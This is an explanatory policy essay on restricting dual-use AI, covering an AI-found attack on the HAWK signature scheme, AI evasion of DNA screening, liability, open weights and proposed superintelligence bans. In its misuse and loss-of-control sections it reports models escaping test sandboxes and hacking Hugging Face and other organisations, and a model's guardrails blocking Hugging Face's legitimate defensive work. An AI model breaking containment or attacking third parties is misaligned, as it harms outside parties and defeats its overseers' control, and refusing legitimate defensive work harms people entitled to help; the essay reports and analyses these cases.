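# Pausing or restricting dual-use AI when rivals keep developing: the options between a ban and free development

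## What dual-use AI is and what can be restricted

Dual-use AI is AI whose abilities serve both beneficial and seriously harmful ends. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines dual-use science as research that can help in fields such as healthcare or energy but could also be used for harm, for example to develop biological or chemical weapons. With AI, the overlap is most worrying in biology and computer security. A model that writes working software can also write malware, and one that summarises scientific literature can also help someone plan an attack. Concern centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest general capability so far. It grew sharply in 2026, when the heads of the leading US AI companies called for slower development. If a company or government holds back, though, its competitors may carry on.

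### The HAWK attack

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand future quantum computers. In a digital signature scheme, the holder of a secret key signs a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Browsers use such schemes to confirm that a website is genuine. Anyone who can work out a usable secret key from the public one can forge signatures. *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026), an announcement by the US standards institute NIST, lists HAWK among the schemes still under consideration in May.

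HAWK hides its secret in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The public key shows the grid in a disguised form, and an attacker has to find the transformation that leads back to the original. The cryptographers Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles had already proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would reduce the problem to a search in about half as many dimensions. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that was not available to the public, was the first to find such a symmetry in HAWK's lattice. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher in charge was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project-management advice.

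The attack reduced the expected work of breaking a deliberately weak version of HAWK, which its designers had released as a target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) gives a running time of under four hours on a single large server. For the two versions meant for real use, the estimates fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², and both attacks remain far from feasible. The attack is usually summarized as halving HAWK's effective key strength, which means that keys would have to double in size to restore the old level of security. That ended the scheme's prospects because its whole appeal was efficiency, as the cryptographer's blog post Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public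 announcement, according to the Qtonic Quantum Research Team (2026), though Anthropic had sent them the attack in June.

Nobody relied on HAWK yet, so the discovery did no harm and kept a weak design from becoming a standard. If banks and browsers had already been using the scheme, the same mathematics would have helped attackers. Full-size keys would still have held, but with much less safety margin, and the next attacker would have had a head start. The model, method and price would have been the same, but because the scheme was in use, it would have mattered a great deal who learned of the flaw first. Anthropic also used the model on AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, and sped up the best attack on a weakened version by a factor of 200 to 800. That attack is still wholly impractical, but the company asks what researchers should do once a model finds a flaw that immediately affects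 systems in use.

The AI model's effect on the outcome for HAWK is hard to judge. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) reports that, in van Gent's view, the earlier work lacked only one modest step, and that a human reached similar results later the same week. Keeping the model switched off might only have delayed the discovery.

AI tools for designing proteins are a similar case from biology. Researchers use them to look for new medicines and for antidotes to snake venom. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft asked whether the tools could also rewrite a toxin so that DNA companies' screening software no longer recognised it. Companies that make DNA to order use this software to check each order, mostly by comparing the sequence with those of known hazards. In Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity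 threat*, Horvitz says the tools could do this. In computer simulations, they produced thousands of altered versions of one toxin that kept its structure and potentially its function, and most of them might have passed the screening. The team spent ten months working quietly with others on a patch, distributed it to DNA companies around the world, and published its findings in October 2025.

The patch has held up so far. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) imitated a customer who orders a disguised gene in small pieces. Two of four patched programs reliably caught even very short fragments, and newer versions of the other two did better than before. Laboratory work with harmless proteins also suggested that current design tools may not be able to produce a protein that both evades the patched software and works. The researchers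 expect this kind of screening to become less effective as the tools improve.

Anthropic controlled the model that broke HAWK, so it could decide who used it. The protein-design tools were open source and already in circulation, so the fix had to go into the DNA companies' ordering systems.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attempts that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations, fraud and biology. It is hard to tell which dual-use requests are attempts at harm. The New York Times, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, mentions a scientist who asked Claude for help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus. Thousands of legitimate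 researchers could make much the same request. Anthropic said that the scientists in its biological cases had evaded its regional blocks and disguised the purpose of their research, and it banned their accounts. It did not name the people or institutions, in part because it was uncertain about their aims.

Loss of control is harm that an AI system causes by acting against the intentions of the people who run it. Many authors reserve the term for more serious cases. Bengio and colleagues apply it to systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it, and they judged in February 2026 that current systems lacked the capabilities for that. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats loss of control as a matter of degree, with a chatbot that circumvents a single guardrail at the mild end. The wider sense is more useful here because it covers what happened in the summer of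 2026.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a large online repository of AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking abilities in an environment with restricted internet access. According to *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026), the models found a way onto the open internet and attacked Hugging Face to achieve the test's goal. No person directed the attack, and the models included a more capable one that OpenAI had not yet released.

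The two kinds of harm call for different remedies. A company can reduce misuse by limiting access, which includes checking who its users are, refusing certain requests and closing accounts. These measures would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in the developer's own test with no outside user involved. To prevent it, the developer needed stronger containment, tighter limits on what a model may do inside the company, training that makes a model behave as intended, or a decision not to build the model yet. Training a model to do what its user wants does not prevent misuse, because the user may be malicious. Some remedies can help with both harms. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the deliberate release of highly autonomous systems among the ways people could lose control, so a rule about release can address loss of control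 as well as misuse.

### Where a restriction can apply, and how strict it can be

AI development depends on inputs, chiefly chips and data. A government can limit a rival's compute, the computing power used to train and run models, by refusing export licences for advanced chips. Researchers can withhold data. Wittmann and colleagues, for example, provide the sequences from their screening study only on request, through a biosecurity organisation.

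The next stage that can be restricted is training. A law could forbid any single training run above a set amount of compute, which regulators usually count in FLOP, or individual arithmetic operations. After training comes internal use, when a company has a working model that outsiders have not seen, as in the Hugging Face case. A rule at this stage might bar the company from connecting the model to the internet, or from using it to build the next model, until it has passed containment tests.

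By mid-2026, governments had begun to act at the point of release. In June, President Trump ordered federal reviews of the most powerful systems before their public release, Fatimah reports, and OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only after a delay the US government had requested. Release is also the last point at which a developer has full control of an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Bengio and colleagues note that nobody can recall such a model after release and that users can remove its safeguards more easily than those of a closed model.

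A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can keep restricting access after release. It can offer a capability first, or only, to vetted users, which is called staged access. It can also withhold some answers from nearly everyone. Anthropic's recent models, including Claude Fable 5, restrict a wide range of dual-use questions about biological research, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. Finally, a law can forbid particular uses without restricting the model itself. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, has urged Congress to ban "catastrophic AI uses" such as creating biological or nuclear weapons, the news site Common Dreams reports.

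In biology, restrictions can also apply outside AI. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, describes the risk as the product of three layers: frontier models, biological datasets and the manufacturing that turns a digital design into a physical substance. DNA screening applies to the manufacturing layer. It works only if customers order from a company that screens, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns that benchtop machines for making DNA could let users bypass such checks.

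Early restrictions, on chips or training, affect harmless and harmful applications alike. Later restrictions spare most of the harmless applications, but the dangerous capability still exists, and they come too late if a system escapes during testing.

At each of these points a rule can be more or less strict:

| Degree | What it means for the developer | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | It may not go ahead, either permanently or until it meets set conditions | A bill by Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban "superintelligent" AI that surpasses human cognition (Common Dreams) |
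| Pause | It must stop temporarily, for a fixed time or until some condition holds | The same bill would halt "advanced" AI development until a federal regulator exists (Common Dreams) |
| Permission on conditions | It may go ahead once it has passed a test or added safeguards | A federal review before public release, if approval depends on the result |
| Duty to disclose | It may go ahead but must report what it does or what goes wrong | Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to reporting serious incidents (Bengio and colleagues) |
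| No rule | It decides for itself | Twelve companies published or updated their own safety frameworks in 2025 (Bengio and colleagues) |

How much a rule restricts AI development depends on what it covers as well as how strict it is. A total prohibition on designing weapons with AI would affect very few developers, while a mild-sounding condition on large training runs could delay every frontier company at once. In this debate, "ban" usually means a prohibition on developing a whole class of AI systems, which is much broader than a ban on one use.

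### Who competes, and the five positions

The closest rivalry is between a few US companies, mainly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In September 2026, Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, described their situation as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. None wants to hold back without a promise that its rivals will do the same. Financial pressure also discourages restraint. Martin points out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell after their leaders spoke of slowing down.

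The United States also competes with China, where companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot build general-purpose models. A US rule on training does not bind them. The two governments are also rivals, and they care about military strength and intelligence gathering as much as about sales.

The third contest is between developers who keep their models closed and those who publish the weights. Open-weight models are useful, particularly to researchers and firms with little money. The best of them trail the leading closed models by months. This contest overlaps with the one between countries, because many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

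A developer that doubts whether its model is safe would lose only time by waiting if it had no rivals. When it does have rivals, waiting may give them the market or a military advantage, and they may develop the dangerous capability anyway. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the others to do. If they all cut precautions to keep up, the result is what Bengio and colleagues call a race to the bottom.

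Views on how to handle dual-use AI fall into five broad positions. Supporters of free development would leave AI capabilities unrestricted and rely on ordinary law and better defences to deal with harm. Supporters of a ban or halt would stop work on the most powerful systems, at least until someone can show how to keep them under control. A third group favours pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it, under conditions that all frontier developers share. A fourth would let general development continue, restrict only the few capabilities that could do catastrophic damage, and limit who may use them. A fifth would deny rivals chips, models and know-how so that the leading country or company can stay ahead.

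## The case for free development

Supporters of free development would let companies build and release AI systems without prior approval or a shared limit on the pace of development. The most powerful supporter is the Trump administration. On 14 September 2026, two days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, President Trump rejected the idea in a series of posts. He argued that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies, that further restrictions could damage economic growth, and that China would benefit from them, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*. He sounded milder in November, when he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management, but he added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation",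 according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

Jensen Huang took a similar position as head of the chipmaker Nvidia, a post he left on 12 November (NPR, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal*, 2026). In September he wanted the industry to go as fast as it could, but he also said it would never ship products before they were ready. Dina (2026) points out in *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* that a few weeks earlier he had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. Huang considers the choice between speed and safety a false one. But Nvidia had a great deal to lose from a slowdown. Its shares fell 3.4 percent on the first trading day after Amodei's essay, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying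 AI risks*.

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March and still chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models scared them. He objected to what they wanted in return, above all a government approval process and an exemption from antitrust law. His objection is less to companies slowing themselves down than to the state helping them slow everyone else.

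### Liability and the other rules that would remain

Free development would leave much existing law in place. Breaking into a bank with an AI model's help would still be a crime. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recommends protecting creators from AI output that infringes their work. The framework also contains proposals on children's safety and energy costs, according to Mollenkamp's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws*, but it opposes any new AI regulator and asks Congress to override many state AI laws. The R Street Institute's *White House AI Legislative Vision Stresses Need for a Pro-Innovation National Framework* supports a single national framework because otherwise the most onerous state laws, mainly from California and New York, could set the national standard. The administration also accepts voluntary standards,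 such as the accord that leading AI companies signed at the White House in September. Its June order for federal reviews before release goes further than a strict version of free development would allow.

For harm that these rules fail to prevent, Sacks relies on product liability. An approval process is a prior restraint, because a developer must wait for an official's consent before it has hurt anyone. Under product liability, the developer releases its model when it likes, and people it injures can sue. The threat of damages gives the developer a reason to be careful, and no official has to predict which models will be dangerous. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks argues that AI companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enable a serious cyberattack. He adds that customers already avoid models that behave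 unpredictably.

The European Union is strengthening this kind of law. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that from 9 December 2026 the EU treats standalone software as a product under strict liability. This means claimants must show that a defect harmed them, but not that the maker was careless.

A well-known weakness of liability is that a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Suppose a firm worth $1 trillion considers a project with a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the firm can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is only $10 billion. A project that earns $20 billion therefore looks attractive to shareholders, even though the expected harm to society is far greater than the gain. AI companies do discuss harm on this scale. Anthropic warned investors in its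 leaked share prospectus that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Basu 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), and nobody could collect damages after an existential catastrophe.

A supporter of liability can reply that the prospect of losing the whole company is enough of a deterrent. That is a good answer for damage up to roughly the company's value, which would include most cyberattacks. Above that value, the penalty stays the same however large the damage is.

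The administration's own proposals weaken the case further. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the White House cautions in its framework against "open-ended liability". If Congress limits what injured people can claim, developers will have less reason to take the care Sacks expects of them.

### Benefits and defence

The simplest argument for free development is that it brings the benefits of AI sooner. A limit on general capability delays medicines and better software along with the dangerous uses, and some people will suffer or die in the meantime from problems that a later model could have solved. Mint's *Trump vows to never stifle AI as he gathers with tech executives* reports a speech in which Trump said he expects AI to be "bigger than the industrial revolution". Supporters of a slowdown accept that it has drawbacks. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*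 reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that safety measures such as monitoring "have significant costs", although he thought slower progress was well worth them.

How much benefit a slowdown would sacrifice depends partly on whether the benefits come from more capable models or from wider use of existing ones. In July 2026 a group of technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), in defence of open-weight models. The signatories want AI to spread into factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and they expect efficient, specialised models to do most of the everyday work there. If they are right, much of the near-term gain would come from using existing models more widely, which could continue while companies slowed work on the next frontier model. The argument from benefits is therefore stronger against limits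 on release and use than against limits on the largest training runs. It is also strong against limits on training when a benefit requires a more capable model, as with the discovery of the HAWK attack.

Defence also needs capable models. Attackers will use any model they can get, including stolen and foreign ones, while law-abiding defenders have to respect the restrictions. Hugging Face had this problem when OpenAI's models broke into its systems. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, but the model's guardrails could not distinguish their defensive work from an attack. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and contained the attack "very quickly", as Yacine Jernite, Hugging Face's head of machine learning, says in Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta warn against premature restrictions of open-weight models*.

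The incident shows that a safeguard against misuse can hinder a defender during an emergency. It is weaker evidence that defenders need the best model. Punto Informatico's *Big Tech USA contro il ban dei modelli AI open source* reports that early tests by British and US government institutes had found GLM-5.2 far less capable in computer security than leading US models. It was still good enough, and it was available. Staged access might have served Hugging Face just as well if Anthropic had vetted the company beforehand, but nobody can vet every future victim in advance.

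Defenders have a harder job in biology than in software. A software company can often repair a flaw within days and send its customers the fix. Microsoft's researchers and their partners needed ten months to patch DNA screening, and a patch doesn't help people who are already infected. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time is riskier when defenders need months to respond.

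### Rules that come too early

Legislators who want to prevent a harm that nobody has seen yet have to guess what will cause it. They usually end up regulating something easy to measure, such as the size of a training run, or a technique that sounds suspicious. If the guess is wrong, the rule burdens harmless work and fails to prevent the harm. It is also hard to repeal once companies have organised themselves around it.

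The open letter's signatories have this worry about distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs. Developers can use it to copy a competitor's closed model without permission, but they also use it every day to improve and test their own models. The signatories ask legislators to target unlawful copying without restricting the technique itself. More generally, they want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

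Waiting for evidence of harm before regulating is sensible when harms start small. The break-in at Hugging Face was serious, but the company recovered, and people learned more about how to contain a model during testing. A legislature can write a much better rule after such an event than before it. But waiting fails when the first evidence is itself a catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, because the rule then comes too late to prevent it. Supporters of free development and their critics disagree in large part about whether smaller accidents will come first and give enough warning.

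### Who gains from regulation

Many critics of the slowdown proposals suspect that the leading companies are writing rules for their own benefit. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control over the officials who are supposed to regulate it. *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a Townhall opinion column, offers the Civil Aeronautics Board as a precedent. The board regulated US airlines and in 40 years never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline).

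Fixed costs weigh most on small companies. A $20 million audit takes a thousandth of the revenue of a company that brings in $20 billion, but it may take everything a start-up has raised. Fewer start-ups survive, and regulators come to depend on the remaining companies for expertise and staff. The columnist argues that liability works differently because its cost rises with the harm a product does. He also objects to Amodei's proposal to place outside evaluators inside AI companies. Like Sacks, he doubts that METR, the evaluation group Amodei suggested, is independent of Anthropic's investors.

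Some of the same objections come from companies that compete with the leading AI companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, wrote that a few commercially aligned firms should not set the rules "behind an antitrust waiver", the Los Angeles Times reports. China's state-run Global Times called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI through technological barriers and "regulatory monopolies", according to the commentator Alberto. Alberto himself thinks Amodei is mostly honest and notes that Amodei called for regulation long before he had the power to shape it.

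Others fear the state more than the companies. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes at length the investor Marc Andreessen, who says that Biden administration officials told him not to fund AI start-ups because two or three big companies would work closely with the government, which would shield them from competition. This is one participant's hostile account of private meetings, but the worry does not depend on it. A government that decides who may build the most capable systems can favour its friends and keep the best systems for itself.

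Regulatory capture is a real risk, and it counts most against licences that competitors help to design. It counts less against a rule that covers only very large training runs, because most start-ups never attempt one, though the rule would still burden a newcomer that wanted to reach the frontier. The motives of Anthropic's leaders do not determine whether audits would prevent accidents. Altman has said that OpenAI can act on safety without waiting for a law or an antitrust exemption, which is roughly what Sacks asked for.

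Free development does not prevent concentration either. Sacks himself describes Anthropic and OpenAI as a duopoly, and they reached that position without a licensing system. A government that declines to write rules also still has power over AI companies. Trump said that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that his administration had already stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Only control AI needs is high IQ President’*. Companies may find a president's case-by-case decisions harder to predict or challenge than a published rule.

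### National strength

Trump wrote in September, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" The reasoning is that AI raises economic output and military power, so the country with the best systems will gain an advantage over all others. If American companies slow down and Chinese companies do not, the American lead shrinks, and the most powerful systems may end up with a government that Americans trust less than their own. Sacks considers China very unlikely to join a global agreement. MeriTalk reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, accepts "rules and guardrails" but has called slowing AI development an "impossible endeavor".

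Trump also insists that the United States is leading "by a lot". If so, a short delay would be less risky for it than for a country that was barely ahead. The argument from national strength is not a reason to reject a limit that China would also observe. It also supports free development only at home, since the administration restricts exports of advanced chips to China.

### Open weights

The case for open-weight models is partly separate from the case for free development, since someone could support open-weight models and still want rules for closed ones. Companies published a letter supporting open-weight models while US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese ones. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, though not Anthropic. Many signatories have a commercial interest. For example, wider use of open-weight models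 could increase sales of chips from firms like Nvidia (Shepard, 2026).

The signatories argue that closed models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, whereas anyone can test an open-weight model for weaknesses and develop safeguards. They compare this with open-source software, which became more secure because many people could examine it. The comparison is only partly apt, because programmers can read source code line by line, but researchers do not fully understand the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Outside testing is still valuable, and testers do not need the developer's permission.

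Open weights also lower the cost of entering the market. A start-up or university can adapt an existing model without paying to train one from scratch, and customers can change suppliers. This is supporters' most direct answer to the concentration of power. However, it is in tension with the argument from national strength, because Chinese companies can download the same models as American start-ups.

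Local control matters most to hospitals, government agencies and other organisations with sensitive data. They can run an open-weight model on their own machines, and no supplier can then withdraw it or change its behaviour. Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 during the attack because no outside company's guardrails prevented it.

The same feature produces the main objection, which is that nobody can recall a model if someone discovers after its release that it can help make a biological weapon. The signatories concede that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. This also weakens liability, since a victim may never find out who altered the model or whom to sue. The signatories reply that closed models are not safe either, because outsiders can breach or misuse them. That is true, but a thief who steals a model does not usually release it to everyone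 at once. Supporters can also argue that foreign developers will publish similar models anyway, but this applies only to abilities that foreign open-weight models already have or will have soon.

### The test of marginal risk

Much of the dispute over open weights is about marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what already exists. To estimate it, an assessor picks a specific harm and asks how much of it attackers could do with search engines, closed models and weights already in circulation, and how much more they could do with the new model as well. The assessor then considers whether defenders could cope with the increase. If criminals can already carry out 100 serious break-ins a year and a new model would raise the number to 104, the marginal risk is four break-ins a year, and blaming the model for all 104 exaggerates the case for restricting it.

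By this test, some frightening demonstrations are poor reasons for a ban. If a model only repeats what is in a textbook, withholding it protects nobody. The protein-design tools in Microsoft's study were already open source, so another tool of the same strength would add little danger. The government tests of GLM-5.2 and of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, suggest that neither gave attackers abilities beyond those of the leading US models in July 2026.

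The comparison depends on safeguards as well as raw ability. The owner of a closed model can refuse requests and close accounts, so the relevant baseline is what an attacker can get from that model with its safeguards on. A weaker model without safeguards may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one that refuses harmful requests.

Small additions also accumulate. If ten releases each add four break-ins a year, the total rises from 100 to 140, yet each release looks minor beside the one before it. An assessor can correct for this by measuring every release against a fixed starting date. Even without that correction, the marginal-risk test is a clear argument for restricting the first open-weight model to reach a dangerous ability, because nothing comparable is yet in circulation.

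## The case for a ban or a halt

Supporters of a ban think nobody should build an AI system far more capable than any before it until someone can show that it is safe. The marginal-risk test compares a new model with what people can already get, so it has no baseline for such a system. The supporters' main concern is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks. Some would also outlaw particular dangerous abilities or temporarily halt the largest training runs.

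### Why stop altogether

Engineers have made most dangerous technologies safer by learning from accidents. After an air crash, investigators find the cause and manufacturers change the design. This works only if people are still in charge after the accident. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that humanity could probably survive even catastrophic misuse of AI, such as attacks with new biological weapons. They don't expect humanity to recover from a system capable enough to take power from people permanently.

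They consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable, and note that the nuclear industry guards against far smaller risks. The 10 percent figure is a judgement, because nobody can measure the risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 percent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at every task, so most gave a lower figure. But the argument doesn't need a number that high. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 percent chance of extinction is an expected loss of 80 million lives. The policy choice depends on how much of that risk a ban would remove, which is even harder to estimate.

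The case also rests on how little developers know about their own systems. Engineers can't read a model's goals from its weights or write in new ones by hand. They can test how a model behaves, but the results are little help in predicting its behaviour in situations unlike the test. In 2026 even containment failed several times. Besides the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models got out of test environments and into the real systems of other organisations. A Meta model hacked another company after a configuration error gave it internet access, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

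These incidents make it hard to trust a developer's assurance that a much stronger system would stay under control, although the damage was limited and none of them proves that a superintelligence would turn on people. Several companies once accepted that they should stop in such circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling or delay new models if the technology outpaced its safeguards, and OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents his bill as a way to hold the companies to these promises.

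A rule against building is also easier to apply than a rule about safeguards. An official enforcing a limit on training has to know how many chips ran and for how long, rather than judge whether the developer ran the right tests and whether the model will behave the same way outside them. The limit also applies before the dangerous model exists. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained it, regulators have to control who runs it as well, which is far more intrusive. But nobody knows how large a training run can be before a dangerous ability appears, so a cautious limit has to be low and will stop many harmless models.

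Supporters don't think there is much time to develop a subtler policy. In November 2026 Meta's AI chief, Alexander Wang, warned that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human control. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

### From a six-month pause to a permanent ban

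In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. The labs carried on, although more than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists had signed the letter, including Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders recalled in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*.

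A statement in October 2025 had a narrower target and no fixed end date. Its tens of thousands of signatories called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Ordinary models could keep improving. The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or which work short of superintelligence would have to stop.

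The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, goes further than either. It would permanently ban any AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains, or that is able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to the sponsors' announcement in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors' first one-page summary, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower threshold, covering systems that "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks.

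The bill would also outlaw systems with a "precursor" trait, which it defines as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Having any one of the six traits it lists is enough. These traits include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to hack into computers, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

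A separate, temporary pause would apply to "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations. Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that this pause would begin at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems. The pause's length would therefore depend heavily on the sitting president, who could prolong it by leaving posts empty or shorten it by approving weak rules.

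Under the bill, violators could go to prison for up to 20 years, and a court could dissolve an offending company. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). It has not become law. In November Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, aimed only at recursive self-improvement, or AI systems building better AI systems.

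### The draft agreement on superintelligence

Neither the 2023 letter nor the 2025 statement explained how a worldwide halt would work. The most detailed attempt is a draft agreement published in November 2025 by Scher and colleagues, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition open to every country. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would make major decisions by consensus. Each council member could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the limits day to day. The draft seeks global membership because Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

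The limits depend on the compute that a training run uses:

| Training run | Compute | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| New model | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, monitoring and methods from an approved list |
| New model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

These limits are low. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the upper limit. The pause in the Sanders and Casar bill starts at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the upper limit.

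The draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, so that no one can train a large model in secret. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. An unmonitored cluster of that size, running at its full rated speed, would need about a week to reach the draft's lower limit of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper limit of 10²⁴. Inspectors would have to find the chips that already exist as well as track new ones.

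Limits on compute alone would not last. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that, as researchers find better methods, the compute needed to reach a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without approval. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

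For this reason the draft also forbids some research, though Scher and colleagues admit that forbidding research is "normally a bad idea". The ban covers research on better methods for making frontier models, such as new architectures and training algorithms, and any research that would make the limits harder to check. It could later extend to other approaches to AI. Scher and colleagues think it could stay narrow because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such work.

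People could still use existing models, and companies could still develop AI for particular purposes, such as self-driving cars. Cleverer prompting would also stay legal, since it doesn't change the model itself.

Countries that joined would get security benefits and access to AI infrastructure. Members would deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that stayed out. If a non-member worked towards superintelligence anyway, members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt the project.

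The halt would end when AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. Possible conditions include a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) and a consensus that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Members would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored project to continue development.

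These conditions are hard to meet during a halt. Researchers could study existing models, but they could not test their methods on much more capable ones, so they would have to infer that the methods would still work. A monitored project that increased capability in small steps would help, but someone would have to approve the first step without direct evidence. Scher and colleagues prefer this approach to letting AI systems do the alignment research during a short pause, because they doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to help and safe enough to trust.

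No government backs the draft. Its drafters accept that the political will doesn't exist, and propose starting with smaller steps such as transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Superintelligence and dual-use abilities

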